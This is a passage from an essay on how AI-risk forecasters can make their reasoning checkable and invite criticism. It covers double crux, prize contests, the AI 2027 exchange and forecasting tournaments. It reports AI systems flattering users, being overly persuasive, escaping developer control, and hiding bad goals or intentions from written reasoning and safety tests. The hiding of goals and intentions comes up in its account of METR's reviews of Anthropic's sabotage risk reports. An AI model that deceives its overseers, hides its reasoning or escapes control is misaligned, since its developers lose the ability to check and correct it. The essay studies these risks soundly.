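> I think there is a 15% chance that, by the end of 2030, an AI agent will keep running for a month outside its developer's control while the developer tries to stop it. This depends mostly on whether agents improve at hacking faster than companies improve at stopping them. I think that is 60% likely, based on two studies I skimmed, and I haven't looked for studies that point the other way. If agents do improve faster, I put the chance of such an escape at 25%, which is a guess, and otherwise I treat it as zero. I have read METR's report on the Hugging Face attack in full and am almost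 certain that the agents broke out of their test, but this affects my estimate much less. A security engineer I trust says 3%. Averaging her figure with mine gives 9%, which is what I would bet on.

A critic of the first version would probably challenge its only concrete claim, the one about Hugging Face. He might point out that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards. Nora could agree and keep her conclusion, because it never depended much on the incident. The critic also can't tell whether "quite likely" means 20% or 80%, or whether the attack already counts as a serious loss of control.

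In the second version, the critic can see that the 60% matters most and has weak support. If he knows of good evidence that defenders are keeping up and persuades Nora to lower it to 30%, her estimate falls to 7.5%. He might instead object that an agent could escape even from a company with improving defences. If he gives that a 5% chance, her estimate rises to 17% (0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 5%). The critic can now correct Nora's reasoning, although it is no better than before and her 25% is still a guess.

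### Legibility, status notes and visible corrections

In *Epistemic legibility* (2022), the blogger Elizabeth Van Nostrand uses "legibility" to mean how easily readers can check a text's reasoning, and insists that it is separate from being right. Her example is a precise figure for England's GDP in 1700, with a named method and a named set of tax records. She made the figure up, so it is almost certainly wrong, but anyone could check it. The claim "Historically, England was rich" may be true, but it gives readers little to check. She thinks the psychologist Carol Dweck is very wrong about praising children, but credits her with describing her experiments so clearly that critics could say exactly where they disagreed.

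Van Nostrand's most persuasive argument is that vague writing shifts work from the author to the critic. If an author says they believe Y because of X, a critic can argue about X. If the author gives no reason, the critic has to imagine every possible reason and answer them all. Early in the covid pandemic, health agencies maintained that the virus was not airborne because its particles were larger than 5 microns, and gave no source. According to Van Nostrand, a researcher spent dozens or hundreds of hours tracing the number and concluded that it probably came from studies of tuberculosis. Many critics will give up on such a claim, so careful authors attract more criticism than vague ones do.

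Van Nostrand also recommends distinguishing evidence from illustration. A case is evidence if the author would change their mind on learning that it was false. If they would reply that there are plenty of others, it is only an example, and critics needn't refute it. She regrets her old habit of searching for an article that agreed with her and linking to the first result. If someone discredited the article, she wouldn't change her mind, because she had never relied on it. She now thinks it more honest to write that she believes something but only vaguely remembers why.

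Many bloggers put a note on "epistemic status" at the top of a post. *Epistemic status*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a definition in which the note covers how confident the author is, how much reputation she would stake on the post and what tests its thesis has passed. Among the real notes collected in *Epistemic status an explainer and some thoughts*, the useful ones are specific. One author writes that his experience of consulting comes from five projects. Another writes that the work took about five hours, plus three for editing. A note that reads only "uncertain" is much less helpful, because readers can't tell from it which claims to doubt.

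Authors also revise their texts, so they should date each version and leave corrections visible. Van Nostrand found it hard to criticise the health agencies partly because their statements from early 2020 had disappeared from view, and she feared that someone would produce a version that differed from what she remembered. A researcher who quietly changes an estimate of 5% to 10% puts her critics in the same position. Readers who quoted the 5% can't tell that she has dropped it, and nobody can test whether her changes of mind are orderly.

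### Five reports of the same number

Nora gave her own 15% separately from the 9% she reached after listening to the engineer. This matters because readers could otherwise mistake copied estimates for independent ones. If five people each report a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, but four of them took the figure from the fifth, the five reports reflect only one judgement.

The average is 10% either way, and the mistake shows up when someone disagrees. If a sixth person studies the question independently and gets 1%, a reader who averages all six reports gets 8.5%, while one who knows that there are only two independent judgements gets 5.5%. The copied figures may also hide useful information. If the four would each have said 2% on their own, the average of all five inside views would have been 3.6%. If the fifth person later finds a mistake and drops to 3%, the other four may go on repeating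 10% for years.

Economists call the general problem an information cascade. Suppose researchers judge in turn whether a new safety technique works, when it is initially as likely to work as not. Each studies it privately, with a two in three chance of reaching the right answer, and hears all the earlier verdicts before announcing her own. If the first two both say it works, the third should agree even if her own study suggests otherwise, because two studies outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so a thousand verdicts may contain no more information than two studies. If the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. Two researchers are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9, so the group ends up wrong one time in five. If 101 researchers had announced their private answers instead, the majority would have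 been wrong less than one time in a thousand.

The cascade is hard to notice because nobody in it reasons badly. Lewis's advice to report the inside view helps here too, but each person should also name whoever moved her away from that view, because two people may defer to different colleagues who both defer to the same person.

### Expertise that is hard to put into words

Skilled people often can't explain their best judgements. In *Limits to Legibility*, Kulveit (2022) compares such people to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo searches through possible sequences of moves, and could print these out for anyone to read. But it also rates positions using a neural network trained on a huge number of games, and nobody can trace a rating back to particular games. If AlphaGo could play only moves it can justify in words, it would play worse.

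Kulveit also thinks that people asked for reasons tend to invent them. In his example, someone has a feeling that a productivity system won't help a certain person. When pressed to explain, they cite two studies they saw on Twitter. The questioner replies that the studies are weak, and they give up their view, although the studies were never the reason for it and the feeling may have been sound. In other cases, a critic refutes the stated reason and the person's mind doesn't change. Someone can therefore publish a sincere list of cruxes and still be wrong about what would change their mind.

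His remedy is to say what experience the intuition comes from. The adviser could reply that he can't explain his feeling, but that it comes from meeting about a hundred people on courses, and that similar feelings have proved right more than half the time. This fits Muehlhauser's rules, which accept intuition as support if the author labels it as intuition. Muehlhauser did much the same when he estimated how likely various animals are to be conscious. He published a table of relevant factors, but told readers that he had reached the probabilities by intuition and filled in the table afterwards.

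The value of such a label depends on the record behind it. "More than half the time" isn't impressive if the system fails most people anyway, because someone who always predicted failure would do as well. For AI risk there may be no relevant record. *Limits to Legibility* attributes much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to taste, and compares a newcomer to a Go novice watching two grandmasters disagree. In the discussion below it, a reader objected that grandmasters have won a great many games, which lets others check their expertise and gave them the feedback to develop it. Another replied that Yudkowsky had been among the first to make many good arguments about AI. That is evidence of skill at making arguments, but much weaker evidence that his feelings about the outcome are accurate. A third reader suggested asking what each intuition predicts,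 which would at least make the difference in taste testable.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that demands for justification can do worse damage. Experts have to justify themselves to non-experts, but many of their real reasons make sense only to other experts, so they feel pressure to give reasons outsiders can follow. Some will invent a respectable reason for what they were going to do anyway. Others will do only what they can defend in public, and some will come to pursue whatever measure the public judges them by for its own sake. For example, the watchdog Charity Navigator long rated charities by how little they spent on overhead. Donors found this easy to understand, but it pushed charities to employ too few people to work well.

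The same could happen to research on AI risk. If outsiders accept test scores but dismiss judgement, researchers may choose to study the dangers that have tests, and omit from their reports any worries they can't yet express clearly. Muehlhauser's rules reduce this pressure by letting an author say she can't explain a view. They don't remove it, because an author who notices that readers ignore anything labelled "intuition" will soon stop using the label.

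Nguyen grants that transparency exposes bias and corruption, and he doesn't conclude that experts should simply be trusted. He thinks transparency does most harm when the audience is the general public and least when it consists of fellow experts. Outsiders can recognise good bridge-builders because their bridges stay up, but in other fields it takes an expert to recognise success. He also thinks transparency is easier to justify when the experts' knowledge doesn't cover the whole task, as with software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, whose developers understand machine learning but have no special knowledge of fairness. Similarly, an AI researcher may know how models learn without knowing how governments would respond to an incident, so she needs people from other fields to check that part of her argument. She can write a technical version for colleagues and a plainer one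 for everyone else, as long as she gives the same reasons in both.

### When hedging becomes a ritual

Statements of uncertainty can also make readers less careful. *Communicate your epistemic status shifts* quotes the journalist Ezra Klein, who asked what happens when a blogger puts "epistemic status, 60%" above 5,000 words of very aggressive argument. Readers might become more cautious, or they might decide that anyone so self-critical must be right. The note also protects the blogger. If the argument fails, she can point out that she gave it a 40% chance of being wrong, and if it succeeds, few people will remember that she was unsure.

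*Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing* offers some support for this suspicion. Its writer admits that she started using the notes as a "hack" to publish half-baked ideas she would otherwise have been uncomfortable sharing. She still defends them as honest and useful, and reports a lot of positive feedback, though readers can like a note without reading the text below it more critically.

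A single confidence figure for a whole text is also hard to interpret, since an author who is 90% sure of each of ten independent claims should be only 35% sure that all ten are true. It is better to state how sure one is of particular claims and let that affect the conclusion, as Nora did when she multiplied her 60% by 25%. An author who claims to be 60% sure of a premise and then writes as if it were settled has stated the uncertainty but not used it in the reasoning.

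Even precise hedges may be inaccurate. Muehlhauser warns readers not to assume that his own predictions are well calibrated. He bases his rules on experience and offers no test of whether writers who follow them state the right level of confidence. Some of his claims could be used in such a test. In a report on insomnia, he called his list of about seventy systematic reviews fairly complete and explained in a footnote that he was 70% confident he had missed fewer than five that met certain conditions. Someone else could repeat the search and count the missing reviews. If he had made twenty independent claims with 70% confidence and about fourteen proved true, readers would have some reason to trust his next such claim about insomnia research, but much less reason to trust one about AI in 2100.

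## Asking for criticism from people who disagree

Nora's rewritten paragraph makes the weak points of her estimate easy to find, but someone still has to look for them. People who agree with her are poorly suited to this because they will overlook the assumptions they share with her. To hear from people who disagree, she can send a few of them a draft, arrange a structured conversation, commission a review, offer a prize or argue in public. These options run roughly from least to most demanding in time and money, counting the critic's time as well as hers.

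### Sending a draft to chosen critics

An author sends critics her draft and a deadline early enough that she can fix mistakes before publishing. When this fails, it is usually because she chose critics who like her or asked them only what they thought. A busy sceptic given forty pages and no specific question may comment only on the introduction.

Having more reviewers doesn't solve the problem. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, along with the forecasts behind it. The project reported that hundreds of people had reviewed the text, though some saw only parts of it. A physicist who writes as titotal later read the code and found that it never used a calculation that the write-up presented at length (*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, 2025). It seems more likely that few of the reviewers had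 opened the code than that they read it and missed this.

A narrow question works better than a broad one. The security engineer gave an escape a 3% chance and Nora gave it 15%. Nora got her figure by multiplying a 60% chance that agents improve faster than defences by a 25% chance that one then escapes, so she could ask which of those two numbers the engineer would change. When comments are private, readers don't learn which objections the author ignored. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI avoids this problem because several of his reviewers' comments are public.

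### Double crux

In a structured conversation, each person is the other's critic. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a method called double crux:

1. Two people choose a claim they disagree about and make it precise enough that they would recognise the answer.
2. Each looks for the cruxes behind their own view.
3. They compare cruxes and look for one they share but answer differently.
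4. They discuss that claim instead, or go and find out whether it is true. If it is still too broad, they start again from there.

Suppose Nora and Felix try this after the Hugging Face attack, when she puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 11% and he puts it at 31%. They discover that they both care whether the agents would have broken out with their usual safeguards on. Felix thinks this 60% likely, and Nora thinks it 10% likely. If someone repeated the test with safeguards and the agents still broke out, he would go to 40% and she would go to 20%. If the agents kept to their task, he would drop to 18% and she would drop to 10%. (These numbers are invented, but they obey the expected-credence rule.)

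The two people have found a double crux, a question whose answer would change both their estimates, so they can investigate it instead of repeating their conclusions. But the answer won't necessarily bring them closer together. They are 20 points apart now, and would be 8 points apart if the agents behaved well but still 20 points apart if they didn't. The gap may stay the same because an answer can change both estimates in the same direction by the same amount.

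Sometimes there is no shared crux. If Felix's 31% rests on ten small considerations, losing any one of them will barely change it. People can also be wrong about their own cruxes, as Kulveit warned. One commentator who tried to justify the method step by step found the case for insisting on a shared crux especially weak. It isn't clear why Felix should ignore a question that would change only his own mind.

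The evidence that double crux works is thin. CFAR describes its explanation as "more of a folk recipe", though its teachers think that even clumsy attempts help. In *Double Crux*, Sabien describes the version in CFAR's handbook as preliminary and tentative. There seems to be no controlled trial. The closest thing to a measurement is the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, in which the best shared question was expected to remove only about 5% of the median pair's disagreement. Those participants could choose from dozens of professionally written questions, so two people talking for an hour probably wouldn't do much better.

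### The ideological Turing test

In an ideological Turing test, someone tries to pass for a believer in a view she rejects. It adapts Alan Turing's proposal that a machine counts as intelligent if people talking to it can't tell it from a human. In the full version, a sceptic about AI risk answers a set of questions as a worried person would, and several worried people answer the same questions sincerely. Judges who are also worried then read all the answers without names and try to pick out the sceptic. The sceptic passes if they do no better than chance.

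In a simpler version, two people each describe the other's view until the other agrees that the description is accurate. Felix might begin by saying that Nora doesn't think the attack was serious. She replies that she thinks it was very serious. He then says that she had thought such an incident was at least 80% likely whether or not a catastrophe lay ahead, so the attack gave her little evidence either way. She agrees, and Felix now knows that their argument is about what they each expected in June, so he doesn't need to convince her that the attack was bad.

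The test finds misunderstandings, but it can't show who is right, because someone can describe astrology well enough to satisfy an astrologer without having any reason to believe it. A good mimic may also pass by copying the other side's vocabulary. With few judges, a pass means little. If each of five judges has a 70% chance of spotting the impostor, a majority will still guess wrong about one time in six. As with double crux, no trial seems to have shown that the test makes people's credences more accurate, and it is best treated as a quick check to run before arguing.

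### A commissioned review of a company's safety case

A commissioned reviewer can see material that the public can't. This matters for AI companies, which hold much of the evidence about their own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that the Claude models Anthropic had deployed as of that summer posed a very low but not quite negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with one review by its own staff and another by METR.

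METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how the reviewers checked the report. Over about two months, they read the full text, including passages Anthropic kept from the public, as well as a draft of the internal review and samples of test data. They sent the company a list of assumptions to confirm, then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen its answers, to check whether the two accounts matched. They completed only one interview before publication and found no substantial inconsistency.

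METR's questions led to at least one important correction. Claude models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic's case relied partly on being able to read it. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning, a claim that an outsider with only the public version of the report could not have known to ask about. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

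METR listed six significant problems and seventeen minor ones in an earlier version of its review, and three significant and nine minor ones in the final version. It agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that the model might pursue bad goals, or recognise that it was being tested, without this showing in its written reasoning. The reviewers thought this unlikely, partly because earlier models hadn't seemed to do it and partly because this one wasn't very capable. They also complained that Anthropic hadn't explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage the company's safety research.

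Later reviews were more critical of the reasoning. In March 2026, METR published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and advised readers to use its review of the original version. That was a good decision, because a review of the corrected report would not have shown what needed correcting. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but was "uncertain" about one of the four main supports for that conclusion, the claim that the model could not hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

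METR also objected to a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. According to Anthropic, none of them thought the model could be turned into a replacement for a junior researcher within three months. But five had originally said that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after the company followed up. They may have misread the question the first time, but METR pointed out that the follow-up could have put pressure on them. Anthropic also appears to have followed up only with people whose answers suggested the model could replace a junior researcher.

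In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The reviewers thought Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion, and that they would probably have disagreed with it if they had seen only the report. They accepted it because of their own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model could automate a key field. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

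In all four of these reviews, METR faulted some of the reasoning but accepted the conclusion that the risk was low. One would expect this from an honest reviewer of fairly safe models, but also from a reviewer reluctant to embarrass the company. Suppose METR would accept such a conclusion 95% of the time if it were true and 50% of the time if it were false (the numbers are invented). Its agreement would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.9. The ratio would be lower for readers who trust METR's independence less, so they should update less. METR's objections are more informative than its agreement, because a friendly reviewer would have had a reason to leave them out.

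Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. An accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and notes that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

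Anthropic's control over what METR could publish was another problem. Anthropic checked the 2025 review for confidential information before publication, though it changed nothing. It could veto the March 2026 reviews, and METR reworded one minor point at that stage. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, still worked under a veto in October and saw only the company's internal report. Anthropic didn't use the veto in either case, but doing so would have left readers without a review.

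The terms have since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the team has six members, who can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. This removes the company's veto over publication, but the social ties remain, and METR still depends on the company for access. METR has acknowledged that it had to take many of Anthropic's claims on trust in 2025, and that its methods would not hold up against a developer who tried to game the review.

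### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

A prize can attract critics the sponsor has never heard of. In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its probability estimates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. It offered $500,000 for a published analysis that moved one of those estimates to a stated threshold.

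| Claim | Fund's credence | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and goes extinct or loses most of its potential | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI arrives by January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

Few funders have been this clear about what would change their minds. Entrants knew that lowering the fund's estimate from 15% to 7% required an argument strong enough to divide the odds by about 2.3, and that raising it to 35% required one strong enough to triple them. Prizes ranged from $15,000 to $1.5 million. Entrants could also win by informing a panel of superforecasters, so the results depended a little less on the fund's willingness to admit that it had been wrong.

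But a prize for changing an estimate rewards persuasion. An entrant with a misleading argument would have earned as much as one with a sound argument if the judges didn't notice the difference. She would also have had no reason to mention opposing considerations.

The competition failed for a different reason. FTX filed for bankruptcy before the end of the year, and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead, who had worked at the fund, added a personal note to the announcement saying that the prizes were now very unlikely to be paid. One entrant had already spent a couple of weeks on research and planned to spend another five. Critics competing for a prize work before the sponsor pays, so they bear the loss if the money disappears.

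In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran a smaller successor to the Future Fund's contest to "continually test our arguments about AI". It asked how likely AGI was by January 2043, and how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control would be if AGI arrived by 2070. It set aside $225,000 for six winning essays and had notified the winners by that September. The Future Fund's largest prizes depended on its credences shifting by a stated amount, but Open Philanthropy had committed to paying for six essays, so we can't infer from the awards whether it changed its mind. A sponsor who wants others to learn from a contest should publish its credences before and after, even if they are the same.

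### A public exchange about AI 2027

In a public exchange, the critic works unpaid and only from what the author has published. titotal wrote his critique of AI 2027 in his spare time, and it was almost as long as the document it criticised. He could be very specific because the AI Futures Project had published its code. He also sent a draft to Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters he was criticising, who checked it for factual errors.

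He examined the forecast of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One of the project's two methods extends METR's measurements of task length, in this case the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The forecasters set this at 15 minutes in 2025 and expected it to double in 4.5 months. They gave about 40% to a "superexponential" case in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The time needed for n doublings is then

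4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

| Task length | Doublings | Months at a constant 4.5 per doubling | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 5 | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 256 hours | 10 | 45 | 29.3 |
| 30 years without a break | 20 | 90 | 39.5 |
| Infinite | no limit | never | 45 |

All the doublings a superhuman coder needs fit into 45 months, however many there are and whatever the starting point. A Reddit user ran the simulation with a starting task length of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the median arrival date was still 2035. titotal granted that such a curve could be a reasonable approximation over a short period, but he thought the forecasters had given little reason to choose it. METR had published only eleven data points, and he found two curves that fit them about equally well. By 2030, one implied an infinite task length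 and the other a task length of a few months.

He also objected that even the case labelled "exponential" sped up over time, because the model assumed in every case that AI would accelerate its own development. One argument for the superexponential curve was that companies now release models sooner after finishing them. He replied that this was evidence against the curve, because if older models were finished longer before their release, real progress has been slower than it looks from release dates.

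The project's preferred method began by estimating when AI would reach the top of a set of machine-learning tests. In the write-up, the forecasters fitted a curve to past scores, but the code instead used dates they had chosen. The fitted curve gave a range from early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. A widely shared graph of the forecast had not come from the model.

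Lifland replied on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo, and awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that the graph misrepresented the model, apologised for it, and dropped the argument about release dates. They promised to explain that the exponential case speeds up and that they had adjusted the test dates by judgement. But they defended such adjustments, and thought it better to estimate an important factor by intuition than to leave it out for lack of data. They called their model the "least bad" one available, and still considered a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 a serious possibility.

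At first they also wrote that the critique would not significantly move their median date, but Lifland later edited the reply to say that it plausibly might. titotal had accused the write-up of a falsehood for leaving out the dates used in the code. He then found them in one of its tables and apologised, though he still thought readers would be misled.

It is hard to say how much the critique changed the forecast. Lifland had already released a revised model that treated the 10% as uncertain and moved the median for his preferred method to 2030, so those changes can't be credited to titotal. In December 2025 the project replaced both models with a new one that has an explicit setting for how much easier or harder each doubling becomes. This was an assumption titotal had singled out as one of the most influential, but others had criticised it too.

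Readers may have learned more from the exchange than the forecasters did. One commenter concluded that AI 2027 reported what felt right to informed people with a good track record, rather than simply extrapolating from data. Lifland mostly agreed. Readers who had taken the forecast for an extrapolation should therefore have trusted it much less afterwards, but those who had always read it as expert opinion had little reason to change their view. Lifland had hesitated to add a prominent warning about this because some readers might then dismiss the forecast altogether, and admitted that this hesitation might be motivated reasoning.

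Public criticism often turns into an argument about tone. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* thanks titotal for the substance of his critique but objects to the word "bad" in its title. Critics can also leave readers without an alternative. titotal declined to offer his own forecast, saying it would be just as shaky, and one reader wondered which model to base decisions on. That is a fair question, but a critic doesn't need a better forecast to show that a calculation has no effect on the result.

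### AI systems as critics

A language model can criticise a draft within seconds at almost no cost. It has been trained on arguments from many sides, and nobody has to worry about offending it. But language models tend to agree with the person they are talking to, partly because companies train them on people's ratings of their answers, and people like to hear that they are right. A researcher can test for this by submitting the same draft twice, once as her own and once as an opponent's. If the objections are much harsher when the draft is presented as an opponent's, the milder ones are weak evidence that it is sound.

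A model that argues against her can also be a problem, because it may be too persuasive. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge whether claims about covid were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. In some sessions, a single AI adviser argued for a randomly assigned answer. In others, two AI debaters argued for opposite answers. Participants could question the AIs in both.

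The share of correct answers rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with two debaters and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. People who started with the right answer kept it only about half the time when a single adviser argued for a wrong one.

Rahman and colleagues give enough detail to calculate how often participants with mainstream views changed right and wrong answers. After talking to a single adviser, those who started with a wrong answer changed it 42% of the time, and those who started with a right answer changed it 36% of the time. People who were wrong were therefore only about 1.2 times as likely to change their answer as people who were right. With two debaters, the figures were 43% and 13%, a ratio of about 3.2. Debate corrected about as many mistakes as the single adviser did and caused far fewer. Among the sceptical participants, debate had a smaller advantage, which could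 be due to chance.

These results may not apply to AI risk. The claims about covid had known answers, and the debaters could cite scientific papers directly relevant to them. Neither side of an argument about catastrophe in 2100 can cite such papers. The study also used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so it doesn't show how persuasive newer models are.

A critic who could persuade anyone of anything would be useless for correcting beliefs, since they would be just as likely to talk people out of true beliefs as false ones. Before a researcher records a new credence after talking to a model, she should find the specific claim that changed her mind, check it elsewhere, and hear the other side argued equally well. Suppose Nora's credence that an agent will escape drops from 15% to 5% after an hour with one model. She can ask another model to argue for 15%. If her credence goes straight back up, she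 has learned how easily she can be persuaded but very little about whether an agent will escape.

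## What happened when opposed groups worked together

Asking opponents for criticism is only useful if people sometimes change their minds when they hear it. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice on AI risk by bringing together people who disagreed to work through each other's arguments. A survey at Harvard tested the easier question of whether an hour with a speaker worried about AI risk changes an audience's views.

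### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and most of the rest were experts on particular dangers, such as AI, nuclear weapons or engineered diseases. Over four stages, they made individual forecasts and worked in teams to refine their forecasts and written reasons. For questions about the distant future, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's answers. They also gave prizes for well-argued reasons, so participants had a financial motive to persuade their opponents.

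As well as persuasion, the organisers wanted a record of what both groups believed, even if both turned out to be wrong. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the organisers, points out that people debating policy usually assume these risks are large enough to matter but rarely state their starting beliefs.

These were the median forecasts for AI by 2100:

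| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years) | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

After months of discussion, the experts' median forecast was still almost six times the superforecasters' for an AI catastrophe (the death of a tenth of humanity) and almost eight times theirs for extinction. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median suggests, roughly, that the experts saw about a 25% chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction, and the superforecasters about an 18% chance. The groups therefore seem to have disagreed much more about whether AI would cause a catastrophe than about whether a catastrophe would end in extinction.

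Experts and superforecasters could agree when they had data. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* observes that they gave similar forecasts of global warming and disagreed only about things that had never happened, such as a global nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a disaster caused by AI. The gap was widest for AI, even though the two groups often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the next few years. The experts' greater worry therefore did not come simply from expecting much faster progress.

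Some participants blamed the lack of convergence on the tournament itself. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI, thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with, but admitted he had been unprepared to explain to sceptics why AI was "underhyped". Another participant noticed that teams exchanged fewer messages over the months. A third complained that most of the worried people understood machine learning only superficially. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never encountered the arguments for extinction risk before, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too short to absorb them.

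### Eight weeks on one disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues designed their 2023 study of eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants partly to test whether those critics were right. Unlike the tournament, it dealt only with AI. The organisers chose sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. For the worried group, they looked for AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

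Before the discussions began, the sceptics read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky and other material that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Participants argued mostly in writing on a private forum, where moderators stepped in if an exchange became combative. Over the eight weeks of April and May, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

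| Credence in an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Median before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean before | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean after | 0.46% | 23.8% |

The sceptics did not move in any clear direction. Five raised their forecasts, not counting one who only corrected a typing error, and four lowered them. Their mean forecast fell while their median rose. In the worried group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised theirs.

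How much closer the two groups came depends on the scale. In percentage points, the gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9. In odds, the worried group's median started about 333 times as high as the sceptics' and ended about 208 times as high. If every such project reduced that ratio by the same factor, it would take about twelve for the medians to meet.

The debate may not have caused even this change. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were beginning to react. Three of the six worried participants who became less worried attributed this to the policy response. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in research now seemed more likely. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which the original estimate had mostly left out. That is closer to correcting an omission than to learning from an opponent.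 Only one of the six cited a consideration about AI risk itself that an opponent might have raised, namely how often other species died out after humans appeared. The study had no comparison group that followed the news for eight weeks without talking to the other side, so we can't tell how much the debate contributed.

The choice of participants also made large changes less likely. Anyone the 2022 tournament had persuaded to raise their estimate above 1% could not join the sceptics in 2023. Many of the worried participants worked on AI safety, so changing their minds could have removed their reason for doing their job. The results are therefore a poor guide to how an informed person without a settled view would respond.

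Another reason for caution is that Open Philanthropy, which funds work on reducing AI risk, helped choose both the worried participants and the sceptics' reading. Any resulting bias should have made the sceptics more worried, but their views barely changed. Open Philanthropy's involvement gives more reason to doubt that the worried group represented everyone who fears AI. People with quite different reasons for worry might have been more persuasive.

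### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for why the two groups disagreed. One was that the groups had not engaged with each other or did not understand each other's arguments. To check this, the researchers asked everyone at the end for the best three arguments on each side. The two groups' lists matched well. For example, both gave the difficulty of killing every last human as a leading argument for low risk, and the difficulty of making AI pursue the right goals as a leading argument for high risk. One sceptic, Blake, summarised the worried side's case so fully from its point of view that he accused the sceptics of "smug dismissiveness".

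Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding, which seems about right. The exercise was not a blind test with judges, and some participants still felt that the other group had misunderstood them. One reader of the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version left out the argument that survival requires many things to go right. The omission matters because the sceptics' leading argument was that extinction requires many things to go wrong.

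The groups also expected different things to happen by 2030, but this explained little of their disagreement about 2100, since even the METR crux was expected to close only a small part of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed better questions, or that perhaps nothing that happens by 2030 could provide enough evidence about the seventy years after it.

They found more support for the idea that the groups differed about the longer term. They asked how likely it was that AI would cause at least one of several bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10. Over the next thousand years, the median worried participant put this at 40% and the median sceptic at 30%. They disagreed about when it would happen:

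| Period | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

(The sceptics' figures add up to more than 30% because the median of a total need not equal the sum of the medians.)

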